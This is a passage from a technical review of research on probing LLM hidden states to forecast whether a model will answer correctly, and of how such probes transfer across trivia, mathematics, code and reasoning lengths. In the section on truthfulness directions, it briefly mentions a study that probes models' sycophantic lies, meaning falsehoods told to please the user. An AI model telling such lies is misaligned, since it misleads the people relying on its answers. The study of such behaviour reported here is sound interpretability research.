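Kazei conjectures that Llama's later training explains its results. In one stage of that training, Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Learning when to decline might have given Llama a clearer internal signal of what it knows, and that signal might work across question sets because the training covered many topics.

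Size is an unlikely explanation, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and has a much smaller margin. But Llama and Qwen also differ in architecture, original training data and every other stage of later training. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one base model, only one of them with the factuality stage, and compare how well their probes transfer. The models Kazei tested have at most 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in larger ones.

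### Cues from format and source

A question's layout, vocabulary and length also reveal which dataset it came from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested how easily a probe can exploit this. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, used to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Their probes predicted the type of reasoning from Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the last prompt token, with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. An identical probe for the source benchmark was also 100% accurate, which is unsurprising because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark.

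Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove everything in the hidden states that the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict. Accuracy dropped to 33.5%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, but accuracy would have dropped even if the hidden states also reflected the type of reasoning. In this design each type of reasoning has its own source, so removing what the source predicts also removes any real difference in reasoning. The study shows convincingly that perfect accuracy can be uninformative, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden states contain no trace of the type of reasoning.

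A question's source could inflate the score of a correctness probe trained on pooled datasets, as the topic could in the earlier example of capital cities and film roles. Qwen3-14B got 93.6% of the inductive questions right, 91.2% of the abductive ones and 73.2% of the deductive ones. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness on the pooled questions. Such a cue would explain poor transfer better than good transfer.

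Controlling for a single text feature avoids the problem with the regression but rules out less. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reports an AUROC of 0.657 for prompt length alone on its programming tasks, and 0.881 for the probe at the end of the prompt. Length therefore can't account for all of the probe's signal, but the topic or kind of program could account for much of the rest.

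Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a broader control, a classifier trained on question summaries from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC for predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. They compared it with a small neural network that used Llama's hidden state at the position where the answer begins. They then split three of the datasets so that the training and test questions came from different domains.

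| Dataset and split | Question only | Llama's hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts), domains mixed | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka (short facts, two-choice questions removed), domains mixed | 0.641 | 0.757 |
| Mintaka, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain (long answers), domains mixed | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 |

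On ParaRel, moving to new domains removed most of the text classifier's advantage over guessing and about half of the hidden-state predictor's. On Mintaka, both kept most of their advantage, and the hidden-state predictor stayed well ahead. These results are some of the best evidence that hidden states add information that transfers better than the question's wording. The result on Explain is evidence against this, because the hidden-state predictor lost a larger share of its advantage than the text classifier did. Seo and colleagues conclude that hidden-state methods generalise poorly to long answers.

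A single confidence score from the model's output predicted errors slightly better than the hidden-state predictor on the new ParaRel domains, with an AUROC of 0.731 compared with 0.703. The researchers told Llama to answer in one word and computed the score from the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. Using only one number probably helped, because it can hold little information about the domain.

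### Probes on another model's hidden states

Another language model of similar size is a much stronger baseline than word counts or a small encoder. Its hidden states carry information about how famous a name is and how complicated a problem looks, but not about what the model being predicted has memorised. Ashuach and colleagues used this baseline for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. To predict each model's successes and failures, they trained one probe on that model's own hidden state at the final token of the question and others on the other models' states.

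On the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage. With the larger Qwen3-32B in the comparison, the difference in AUROC between a model's own states and the best alternative ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 on the factual sets. Only Gemma's states had a clear advantage, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' successes, so they may simply represent the questions better.

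A model-specific signal may be present even if it gives no advantage on ordinary questions. Any two of the models had the same outcome on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics, so a state that reveals whether Gemma knows a fact is also a good predictor of whether Llama knows it. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

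Among these questions, probes on the model's own states did better on factual ones than probes on other models' states, in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits with the model retrieving facts from memory. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any layer. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, probes on other models' states often did better, although any two models differed on only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematical problem determines its difficulty, and that any competent model can represent that structure.

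The advantage of a model's own states on factual questions is real but small. With Qwen3-32B included, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three smaller models. The published figures imply that the own-state probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so they barely predicted which of two disagreeing models would be right. Choosing the best layer raised their scores to between 0.53 and 0.59. The test also favours a model's own states, because it keeps only the questions on which the other model's success is misleading. This selection could create an advantage only if some hidden states contained model-specific information, so the main conclusion holds, but the advantage would be smaller on ordinary questions.

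Much of the signal the probes use seems to come from names and topics. The researchers reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns, then trained probes on the model's state after that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original advantage over guessing on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM1K they scored 0.49. The list could still activate facts the model learned in training, so the result doesn't show whether the probes detect those facts or only how well known the names are. The result does help explain why a probe trained on facts might transfer to other facts but fail on word problems.

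Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one dataset, so none of these comparisons tested transfer. A direct test would train one probe on Llama's states and another on Gemma's, both to predict Llama's successes on trivia, and then apply both to a new task. If they transferred equally well, shared difficulty would be enough to explain the transfer.

Experiments with fine-tuned models give only weak evidence about whether a model has private knowledge of its own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict success on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, from the question alone. Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted the same for Llama with 78.2% accuracy. They conclude that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness.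 But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model.

Difficulty that models share is useful in practice, whatever its source. *LLM Router* (2026) uses an open model's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether other models will succeed, including closed ones whose hidden states outsiders can't record. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports evidence that the difficulty a model encodes differs from human judgement. Models could still share difficulty with each other, because they might all differ from humans in the same ways.

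### Correctness or the model's own opinion

A probe could depend on the model and still not detect correctness. A model's judgements of its own answers are usually right, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to detect those judgements instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using wrong answers that the model judged right and right answers that it judged wrong. Probes trained in the usual way often ranked these wrong answers above the right ones.

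The difference was clearest when the directions were transferred between two domains. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the direction associated with the model's judgement scored above chance whichever domain it came from, while the direction associated with actual correctness scored below chance in every case. Neither the likelihood nor the length of the answers explained the result.

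Lu's probes used hidden states from finished responses, which already contained an answer to evaluate. At the end of the prompt, the model has not yet answered, and the nearest equivalent is the confidence that the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues seems to capture. If this confidence is what transfers, the direction carries information about the model beyond the difficulty of the question.

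## Whether a failed transfer means the signal is missing or points elsewhere

A probe can do badly on a new task for three reasons. The model's hidden states may contain nothing that predicts its errors on that task, in which case no probe on those states will work. The states may separate right answers from wrong ones along a different direction, in which case the user needs a new probe. Or the old direction may still rank the items well, and the user only needs a new threshold.

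### Telling the three apart

A misplaced threshold lowers accuracy but not AUROC, as with Ministral 8B on the city questions. If AUROC falls too, training a fresh probe on the new task can help show whether the signal is missing. The classifiers of Vaddi and Vaddi did poorly on code even after training on code, so there was little signal for the trivia classifier to find. On GSM8K, the trivia direction of Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance, but fresh directions worked moderately well, so the signal was present and the trivia direction pointed elsewhere. In such cases, comparing the old and new directions gives some idea of how far apart they are.

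Refitting the probe is not conclusive, whether it succeeds or fails. A new probe can fail even when the signal is present, because it has too few training examples, reads the wrong layer or is linear when the classes need a curved boundary. It can also succeed by learning a cue unrelated to what the first probe detected.

A predictor's probabilities can be inaccurate even when it ranks answers well. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which probes reasoning models after they have begun to answer, reports both calibration error, which measures the accuracy of the probabilities, and AUROC, which measures the ranking. Its probes generalised across mathematics datasets, but those trained on GSM8K and MATH gave less reliable probabilities on AIME, a harder competition.

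### Probes trained on misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the refit and compared directions in *The Confidence Manifold*. Each item is a question followed by an answer from the dataset. The probe reads the hidden state at the answer's last token, and the label records whether the answer is correct. The model generates no text, so the probes are not pre-generation predictors. The results show how a model represents the correctness of text it is given, and they bear on forecasts only by analogy.

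The researchers first compressed each hidden state to five coordinates with partial least squares, which finds the directions most strongly associated with the label. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA and applied it to SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify). Across eight models, the probe's average AUROC on these three sets ranged from 0.39 in Mistral 7B to 0.66 in Qwen2-7B. Probes refitted on each set averaged 0.68 to 0.93.

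A fifth dataset, HaluEval, gave the most extreme result. The TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, while refitted probes reached about 0.99. The absolute cosine similarity between the original and refitted directions was 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that transfer failed because the signal pointed in a different direction, not because it was missing.

That is convincing for the three ordinary sets, at least in the larger models. The HaluEval refit is weaker evidence than its score suggests. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 0.58 within SciQ and 0.55 within CommonsenseQA, but 0.98 within HaluEval. Better factual knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a gap in a model that small. The refitted probe more likely detects something about how the wrong answers were written. If so, the two directions differ because they represent different things.

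### What a score below chance reveals

If a new dataset contained no signal, the old probe's AUROC would be about 0.5. With 100 right and 100 wrong items, chance shifts AUROC by only about 0.04 either way, so a score of 0.18 can't be a chance result. The old direction must separate the two classes, with wrong items usually scoring higher than right ones. An AUROC of 0.18 therefore gives more information about the new dataset than one of 0.5.

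Being nearly perpendicular doesn't produce such a score. With round clouds and a refitted AUROC of 0.99, a cosine of −0.08 would give the old probe about 0.43. The clouds can't be round, then, and the cosine has to take their shape into account. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a version that does:

cos_S(w, v) = wᵀSv / √(wᵀSw · vᵀSv)

Here w is the old probe, v is the probe trained on the new data, and S is the covariance of the new data. Coordinates along which the states hardly vary count for little. The formula for AUROC given earlier shows why this should work. If S is the covariance within each class and v is the best direction, S⁻¹d, then

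Φ⁻¹(transfer AUROC) = cos_S(w, v) × Φ⁻¹(refitted AUROC)

The weighted cosine is thus the share of the separation that the old probe keeps, and the plain cosine equals that share only for round clouds. For Llama 3.2 1B, which went from 0.18 to 0.99 on HaluEval, the weighted cosine would have to be about −0.4.

Ying and colleagues tested the weighted cosine on Llama 3.3 70B with probes applied to the tokens of an answer. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. This may explain how the trivia direction could work on arithmetic despite a cosine of 0.06. However, using the weighted cosine to predict transfer requires first training a probe on the new task.

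TruthfulQA is a likely source of reversed signs because its wrong answers are popular misconceptions. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three sets. A probe trained on TruthfulQA might learn to give lower scores to answers that sound familiar, but on other datasets the familiar answer is usually right. Mistral's transfer score of 0.39 fits this explanation but is unreliable, because its transfer scores varied by about 0.20 between random seeds.

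Reversals also occur at the end of the prompt. They appear with the negated statements of Poulis and colleagues and, among true forecasts, when Qwen 2.5 7B's medals direction is applied to arithmetic.

### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

One possible remedy is to train the probe on a different label. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the model's uncertainty instead of whether its answer is correct.

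Their measure, semantic entropy, comes from Farquhar and colleagues. The model answers the same question ten times with random sampling, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

If ten sampled answers all mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0. If five share one meaning, three share another and two share a third, it is 1.03. Kossen and colleagues split these values into high and low and trained a logistic regression probe to predict which a question would produce. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the trained probe can be used without repeated sampling.

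The probes predicted high or low entropy only slightly less well at the last token of the prompt than at the end of the answer, where AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95. With Llama 2 7B, recognising the question format was probably enough for a high score on the biomedical set, BioASQ, because many of its questions are yes-no and leave little room for answers to differ in meaning.

The researchers tested probes at the end of the prompt only within datasets. They measured transfer at the end of the finished answer, training each probe on one dataset and testing it on the others. In these transfer tests, uncertainty probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, by an average of 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points depending on the model and answer length. Within datasets, the two kinds were about equal. The averages compare probes from different layers, but in Llama 2 7B the advantage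 held across various layers. This is good evidence that the choice of label affects transfer, but it doesn't show that an uncertainty forecast made before the answer would transfer better.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two labels at the last token of the prompt in four newer models, again within datasets.

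| Dataset | Uncertainty probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 |

These are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models. The correctness probe did better in 9 of the 12 individual comparisons, and the three where it did worse were all on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the small differences mean little. Combining the probes improved detection on trivia by 0.006 to 0.038 in all four models, which suggests the probes capture partly different information.

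Uncertainty cannot fully stand in for correctness, because a model that is confidently wrong gives the same wrong answer every time. Many of Qwen3 4B's errors on trivia had a semantic entropy of zero for this reason. Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, which targets such errors. A probe may therefore still predict uncertainty after transfer but miss confident errors.

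Some later scores for "semantic entropy probes" don't test the original idea. The probe of that name in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, combines hidden states from before and after the answer and is trained on correctness labels.

### Training on several datasets at once

The other main remedy keeps the correctness label and varies the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this early and on a large scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They tested whether a single hyperplane, the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between two classes, could separate true from false across many tasks. Their probes, too, were applied to answers supplied to the model, and took as input the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token.

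In Llama 2 7B, a logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54.4% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task raised that average to 69.2%, even though the eight test datasets came from three kinds of task not used in training. A difference-of-means probe averaged 70.5% in Llama 2 7B and 77.1% in Mistral 7B. Using more varied datasets helped much more than using more examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

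Liu and colleagues classified each item by whether its score was above zero and reported only accuracy, so a general shift in the scores could have caused part of the original drop to 54.4%, even if the probe's direction transferred. Joint training also exposes a probe to the shifts between datasets, so some of the gain may come from a better-placed boundary.

Cho and colleagues used AUROC, which removes that ambiguity. They trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The table shows averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column is the joint probe's advantage over guessing divided by the refitted probe's advantage over guessing.

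| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other sets | Refitted on the test set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 19% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 74% |
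| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 93% |

Joint training worked in the five models with at least a billion parameters and barely helped the GPT-2 models. Those five are also the only instruction-tuned models, so either size or tuning could explain the difference. The sizes of the gains are also uncertain, because a breakdown by dataset in the same paper implies an average of 0.65 for Qwen2-1.5B's TruthfulQA probe instead of 0.53, which would reduce the model's gain from 0.32 to 0.20.

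More importantly, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on varied datasets. TruthfulQA is an unusual starting point, and the joint probe for SciQ also learned from CommonsenseQA and FEVER, either of which might have transferred well alone. Averaging three directions that each scored near chance would give another direction near chance, so some of the added sets probably transferred better than TruthfulQA. To isolate the effect of variety, the joint probe would need to be compared with the best probe trained on any one of these datasets.

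Noise in training can also produce a poor direction. In Qwen2-7B, a TruthfulQA probe on all 3,584 coordinates scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. After compression to five coordinates, it scored 0.64 and 0.61 with no new training data. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with probes on generated answers. Probes on raw hidden states were among the best on the dataset they were trained on, but they lost much of their lead on new datasets. Probes on compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, declined less. Larger networks generally transferred worse than linear probes.

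### A shared direction or a compromise

A joint probe that works on several tasks doesn't have to correspond to anything the model uses. Suppose three tasks have perpendicular class differences, each class's activations spread equally in all directions, and each task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.92. Adding the three directions gives a vector with a cosine of 0.58 to each, and the table shows how it would score. In the second row, the directions are assumed to share a component that gives every pair a cosine of 0.5.

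| | One task's probe on another task | Joint probe on its training tasks | Joint probe on a fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Shared part | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A probe that only compromises between the separate signals of its training tasks does quite well on all of them, so you can detect this only by testing it on a task left out of training. In such tests, Cho and colleagues' results suggest that tasks share some signal in the larger models. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they left out whole kinds of task. But the shared signal could still be an artefact, because they had GPT-4 write false answers for many of their datasets, and a joint probe could partly learn to recognise GPT-4's style. That style can't explain the whole result, since the probe also worked on story completions, a multiple-choice task for which they took wrong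 answers from the dataset itself.

Ying and colleagues looked for both kinds of direction in one model. They tested five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), plus lies told to please the user and a setting in which the user expects falsehoods. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the lies told to please the user and on the expected falsehoods. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. They take this as confirmation that a general direction exists, but every tested domain was also in the training data, so a direction that was only a compromise between the domains would have done well too.

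Their erasure experiments are more informative. They removed from the hidden states whatever a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes for the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own data, so none of them needed the direction it shared with the erased kind. In a separate experiment, they removed the general and partly shared directions first, and each domain still had directions that were accurate there but nearly useless elsewhere. General and domain-specific signals evidently coexist, and a probe trained on one dataset can pick up any mix of the two.

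Changing the hidden states gives some evidence for a compromise. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues pushed the states along each direction and measured the change in the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers to factual questions. The narrow directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect the output. But the effects are small, and using only factual questions favoured the narrow factual directions. The direction for lies that please the user lowered the difference even more than the general one did.

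A cleaner test for forecasts would be to train a joint probe on the model's states at the end of the prompt, leave out an entire kind of task, and compare the result with the best single-dataset probe. If the model relies on one shared signal, removing the joint probe's direction should then make newly trained probes less accurate on every task. Kadavath and colleagues came closest with their joint training, but that training also changed the model itself, so it may have created the shared signal.

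## Whether predictors carry over from recalling facts to reasoning and code

On GSM8K, the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored at most 0.60. A predictor trained on facts might fail on problems that a model has to work out for two main reasons. First, the outcome may still be open at the end of the prompt. A model recalling a fact may have found it, or failed to, by the end of the question, but solving a word problem or writing a program can take hundreds of tokens, and the decisive mistake may come at any of them. Second, the prompt may largely fix the outcome, but the hidden states may represent the chance of success along a different direction than they do for facts. In that case, a new probe trained on these problems should work.

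### Probes trained on mathematics and programming

Probes trained directly on mathematics and code do work. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes for seven open models on school and competition mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons.

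To label each problem, the researchers sampled five answers from GPT-OSS and up to 50 from the smaller Qwen models. Some probes predicted the success rate, which is the share of answers that were right. Others predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the most common of five answers was right or, for code, whether at least one of five programs passed the tests. Every probe read one of the last few tokens of the prompt, after the question and before the answer.

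Probes trained on MATH to predict whether the most common of five answers would be correct scored 0.74 to 0.86 on 5,000 held-out MATH problems, and those trained on GSM8K scored 0.63 to 0.77 on GSM8K. Scores on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. Most scores were above 0.7, so the model's state at the end of the prompt does carry a signal on the kind of problem where the trivia direction gave little or none. The researchers used this signal to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning level for each MATH problem, and matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost.

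Much of this signal may come from the problem's wording. As a text baseline, a linear classifier used the words in each problem, giving more weight to distinctive ones. For GPT-OSS on MATH, it scored 0.77 to 0.78, while the probes scored 0.84 to 0.86. For the three smaller models on LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.83 to 0.86, while the probes scored 0.81 to 0.91.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested a probe on one model, Qwen3-4B, which solved 178 of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks on its first attempt. Di Cicco compared the probe only with prompt length. When Di Cicco removed from the hidden states everything that length could linearly predict, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a classifier that used their words might have come much closer to the probe than length did. The study did not test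 transfer.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's step-by-step reasoning would reach the right answer. They compared it with a stronger text baseline, a classifier built on the older language model BERT. Half of the answers in each set were correct, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows prediction accuracy before the model had written anything.

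| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B, hidden state | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Mistral 7B, hidden state | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The hidden state gave the best predictions in every comparison, but with 1,000 test problems in each set, the smallest leads could be due to chance. The researchers stopped every answer at 512 tokens. Llama's answers to the Olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens, so many probably reached the limit, and the predictor may partly have learned which solutions would be cut off. The researchers trained and tested each predictor on problems from the same set, so these results don't show whether any of them would transfer.

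### What people find hard and what the model finds hard

A mathematics probe could transfer by detecting how hard a problem is for people, which doesn't depend on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared this with how hard problems are for the model, using American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems that had difficulty scores based on students' results. They evaluated the probes by Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree exactly.

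| Predicting | Probe | Words in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 |

Human difficulty is much easier to predict from the hidden states, and a good deal of it can be predicted from the problem's words alone. A probe that relied on human difficulty might transfer well to other problems or another model, but only while models fail on the same problems as students, which becomes less true as models improve. As GPT-OSS reasoned longer, the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probes predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

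The probes detected more than human difficulty, however. At every reasoning level, they predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the students' actual difficulty scores did.

The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the probes for success rate. With five samples per problem, a success rate can take only six values, and a strong model gets many problems right every time. If GPT-OSS solved three quarters of the problems on all five attempts, those problems would tie for the highest success rate. A probe that gave every problem a different score could then reach a correlation of at most 0.76, even if its ranking were otherwise perfect. This can't explain the whole gap, because the two Qwen mathematics models had 50 samples per problem and their probes still reached only 0.64.

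### The effect of longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might make success harder to forecast if mistakes can happen at any step. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a linear probe's average AUROC for GPT-OSS fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Replacing the probe with a small neural network brought the average back to 0.76. They suggest that the signal remains but becomes harder for a linear probe to use.

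The scores for the separate datasets don't support that explanation. The AMC problems were not part of the average.

| Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | High effort, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
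| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 |

AIME 2025, a hard school competition, accounts for about four fifths of the drop in the average. It has 30 problems, and GPT-OSS solved 28 of them at high effort, so both the 0.375 and the 0.858 depend on how a probe ranked two failures. With so few failures, chance alone typically shifts AUROC by about 0.2. The recovery comes entirely from AIME, since the neural network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

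There is better evidence for a smaller effect. On the AMC test set, which has nearly 3,000 problems and hundreds of failures at every level, AUROC fell by 0.10, but on MATH it didn't fall. Different versions of Qwen2.5 7B also suggest some effect. On MATH, a probe scored 0.838 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.739 for the version that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. However, the base version scored only 0.769, so other differences in training matter too.

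The researchers trained a new probe for each reasoning level, so their results don't show whether a probe trained at low effort would work at high effort. It may not, because a model can solve some problems only when it has more room to reason. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens to solve problems from MATH. On the problems that needed more than a few tokens of reasoning, the share that Ministral 3 3B could reliably solve rose from 0% to 79% as the limit increased, while Gemma 4 E4B's share stayed at 10% to 12%. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt is the same at every limit. A predictor trained on that state and the results of Ministral's short attempts would therefore keep predicting failure on problems that Ministral could solve with more tokens.

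### How much the prompt can settle

The prompt-final state is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the best possible probe ranks problems by the model's true success rates. Its AUROC depends on how those rates are spread. If a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a perfect ranking scores 0.90. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it scores 0.83, and if the model solves every problem 50% of the time, it scores 0.5.

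Results from repeated attempts suggest that this limit is fairly high for reasoning and code. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1 was correct, based on how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and got an AUROC of 0.873. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to about 80,000 runs by coding agents, systems in which a language model edits files and runs programs over many turns. It reports an AUROC of 0.945, although part of that came from differences between the three models in the data.

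Two newer models each made ten attempts at each of 500 real software problems. One model had both successes and failures on 41% of the problems, and the other on 35%. On the rest, a model's ten attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A long solution therefore doesn't make the outcome unpredictable, so length is a poor explanation for a forecast that does no better than chance.

Reading a little further into the answer doesn't seem to help much in telling right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe on hidden states from early in the reasoning. After four tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem. In the agent study, probes on the hidden states after one to ten turns averaged about 0.51 on the same kind of comparison. Signals from the agents' visible behaviour did improve later, reaching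 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty for one group of models.

A forecast made at the prompt is therefore more useful for deciding which problems to attempt, or which model to use, than for managing a single attempt. In simulations with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that choosing tasks by estimated difficulty led to many more solved tasks than stopping unpromising runs early.

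Afzal and colleagues offer different evidence that the outcome is settled early. For Llama on the Olympiad problems, their predictor was 76.4% accurate before the answer began and 75.9% once it was complete. They infer that the model encodes key information early. But the predictor still misclassified about a quarter of the finished solutions, which were already right or wrong, so the lack of improvement may mean only that it was poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. On AQuA, accuracy did improve by the end, from 60.0% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral.

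### Transfer between sets of mathematics problems

If success at mathematics has its own direction, a probe trained on one set of problems should work on another. An appendix to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests this with MATH, GSM8K and AIME. The table leaves out AIME because its scores are based on so few cases. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, solved one of the 30 problems, so the GSM8K probe's perfect score there means only that it ranked that problem first. The scores for GPT-OSS on GSM8K differ slightly from those in the previous table because the paper gives two sets of results.

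| Model | MATH probe on GSM8K | GSM8K probe on GSM8K | GSM8K probe on MATH | MATH probe on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.794 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.515 | 0.640 | 0.589 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.710 | 0.761 | 0.662 | 0.845 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.725 | 0.629 | 0.540 | 0.850 |
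| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.860 |

In the three Qwen models, a transferred probe keeps 76% to 89% of the advantage over guessing of a probe trained on the test set. A probe trained on MATH scores about 0.7 on GSM8K in every model except DeepSeek's. So a probe can transfer to GSM8K, although the direction learned from trivia could barely rank its problems. But the two results come from different models, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues encouraged theirs to answer without reasoning, so the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

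Transfer from GSM8K to MATH is much weaker in the models that reason at length, where the GSM8K probes keep 11% to 47% of the advantage. The failures of such models may have less in common from one set of problems to another, but two models are too few to establish this. A shortage of failures to learn from is a less likely reason. GPT-OSS fails on only 6% to 10% of GSM8K problems, but Qwen2.5 Math 7B fails even less often, and its GSM8K probe scores 0.794 on MATH.

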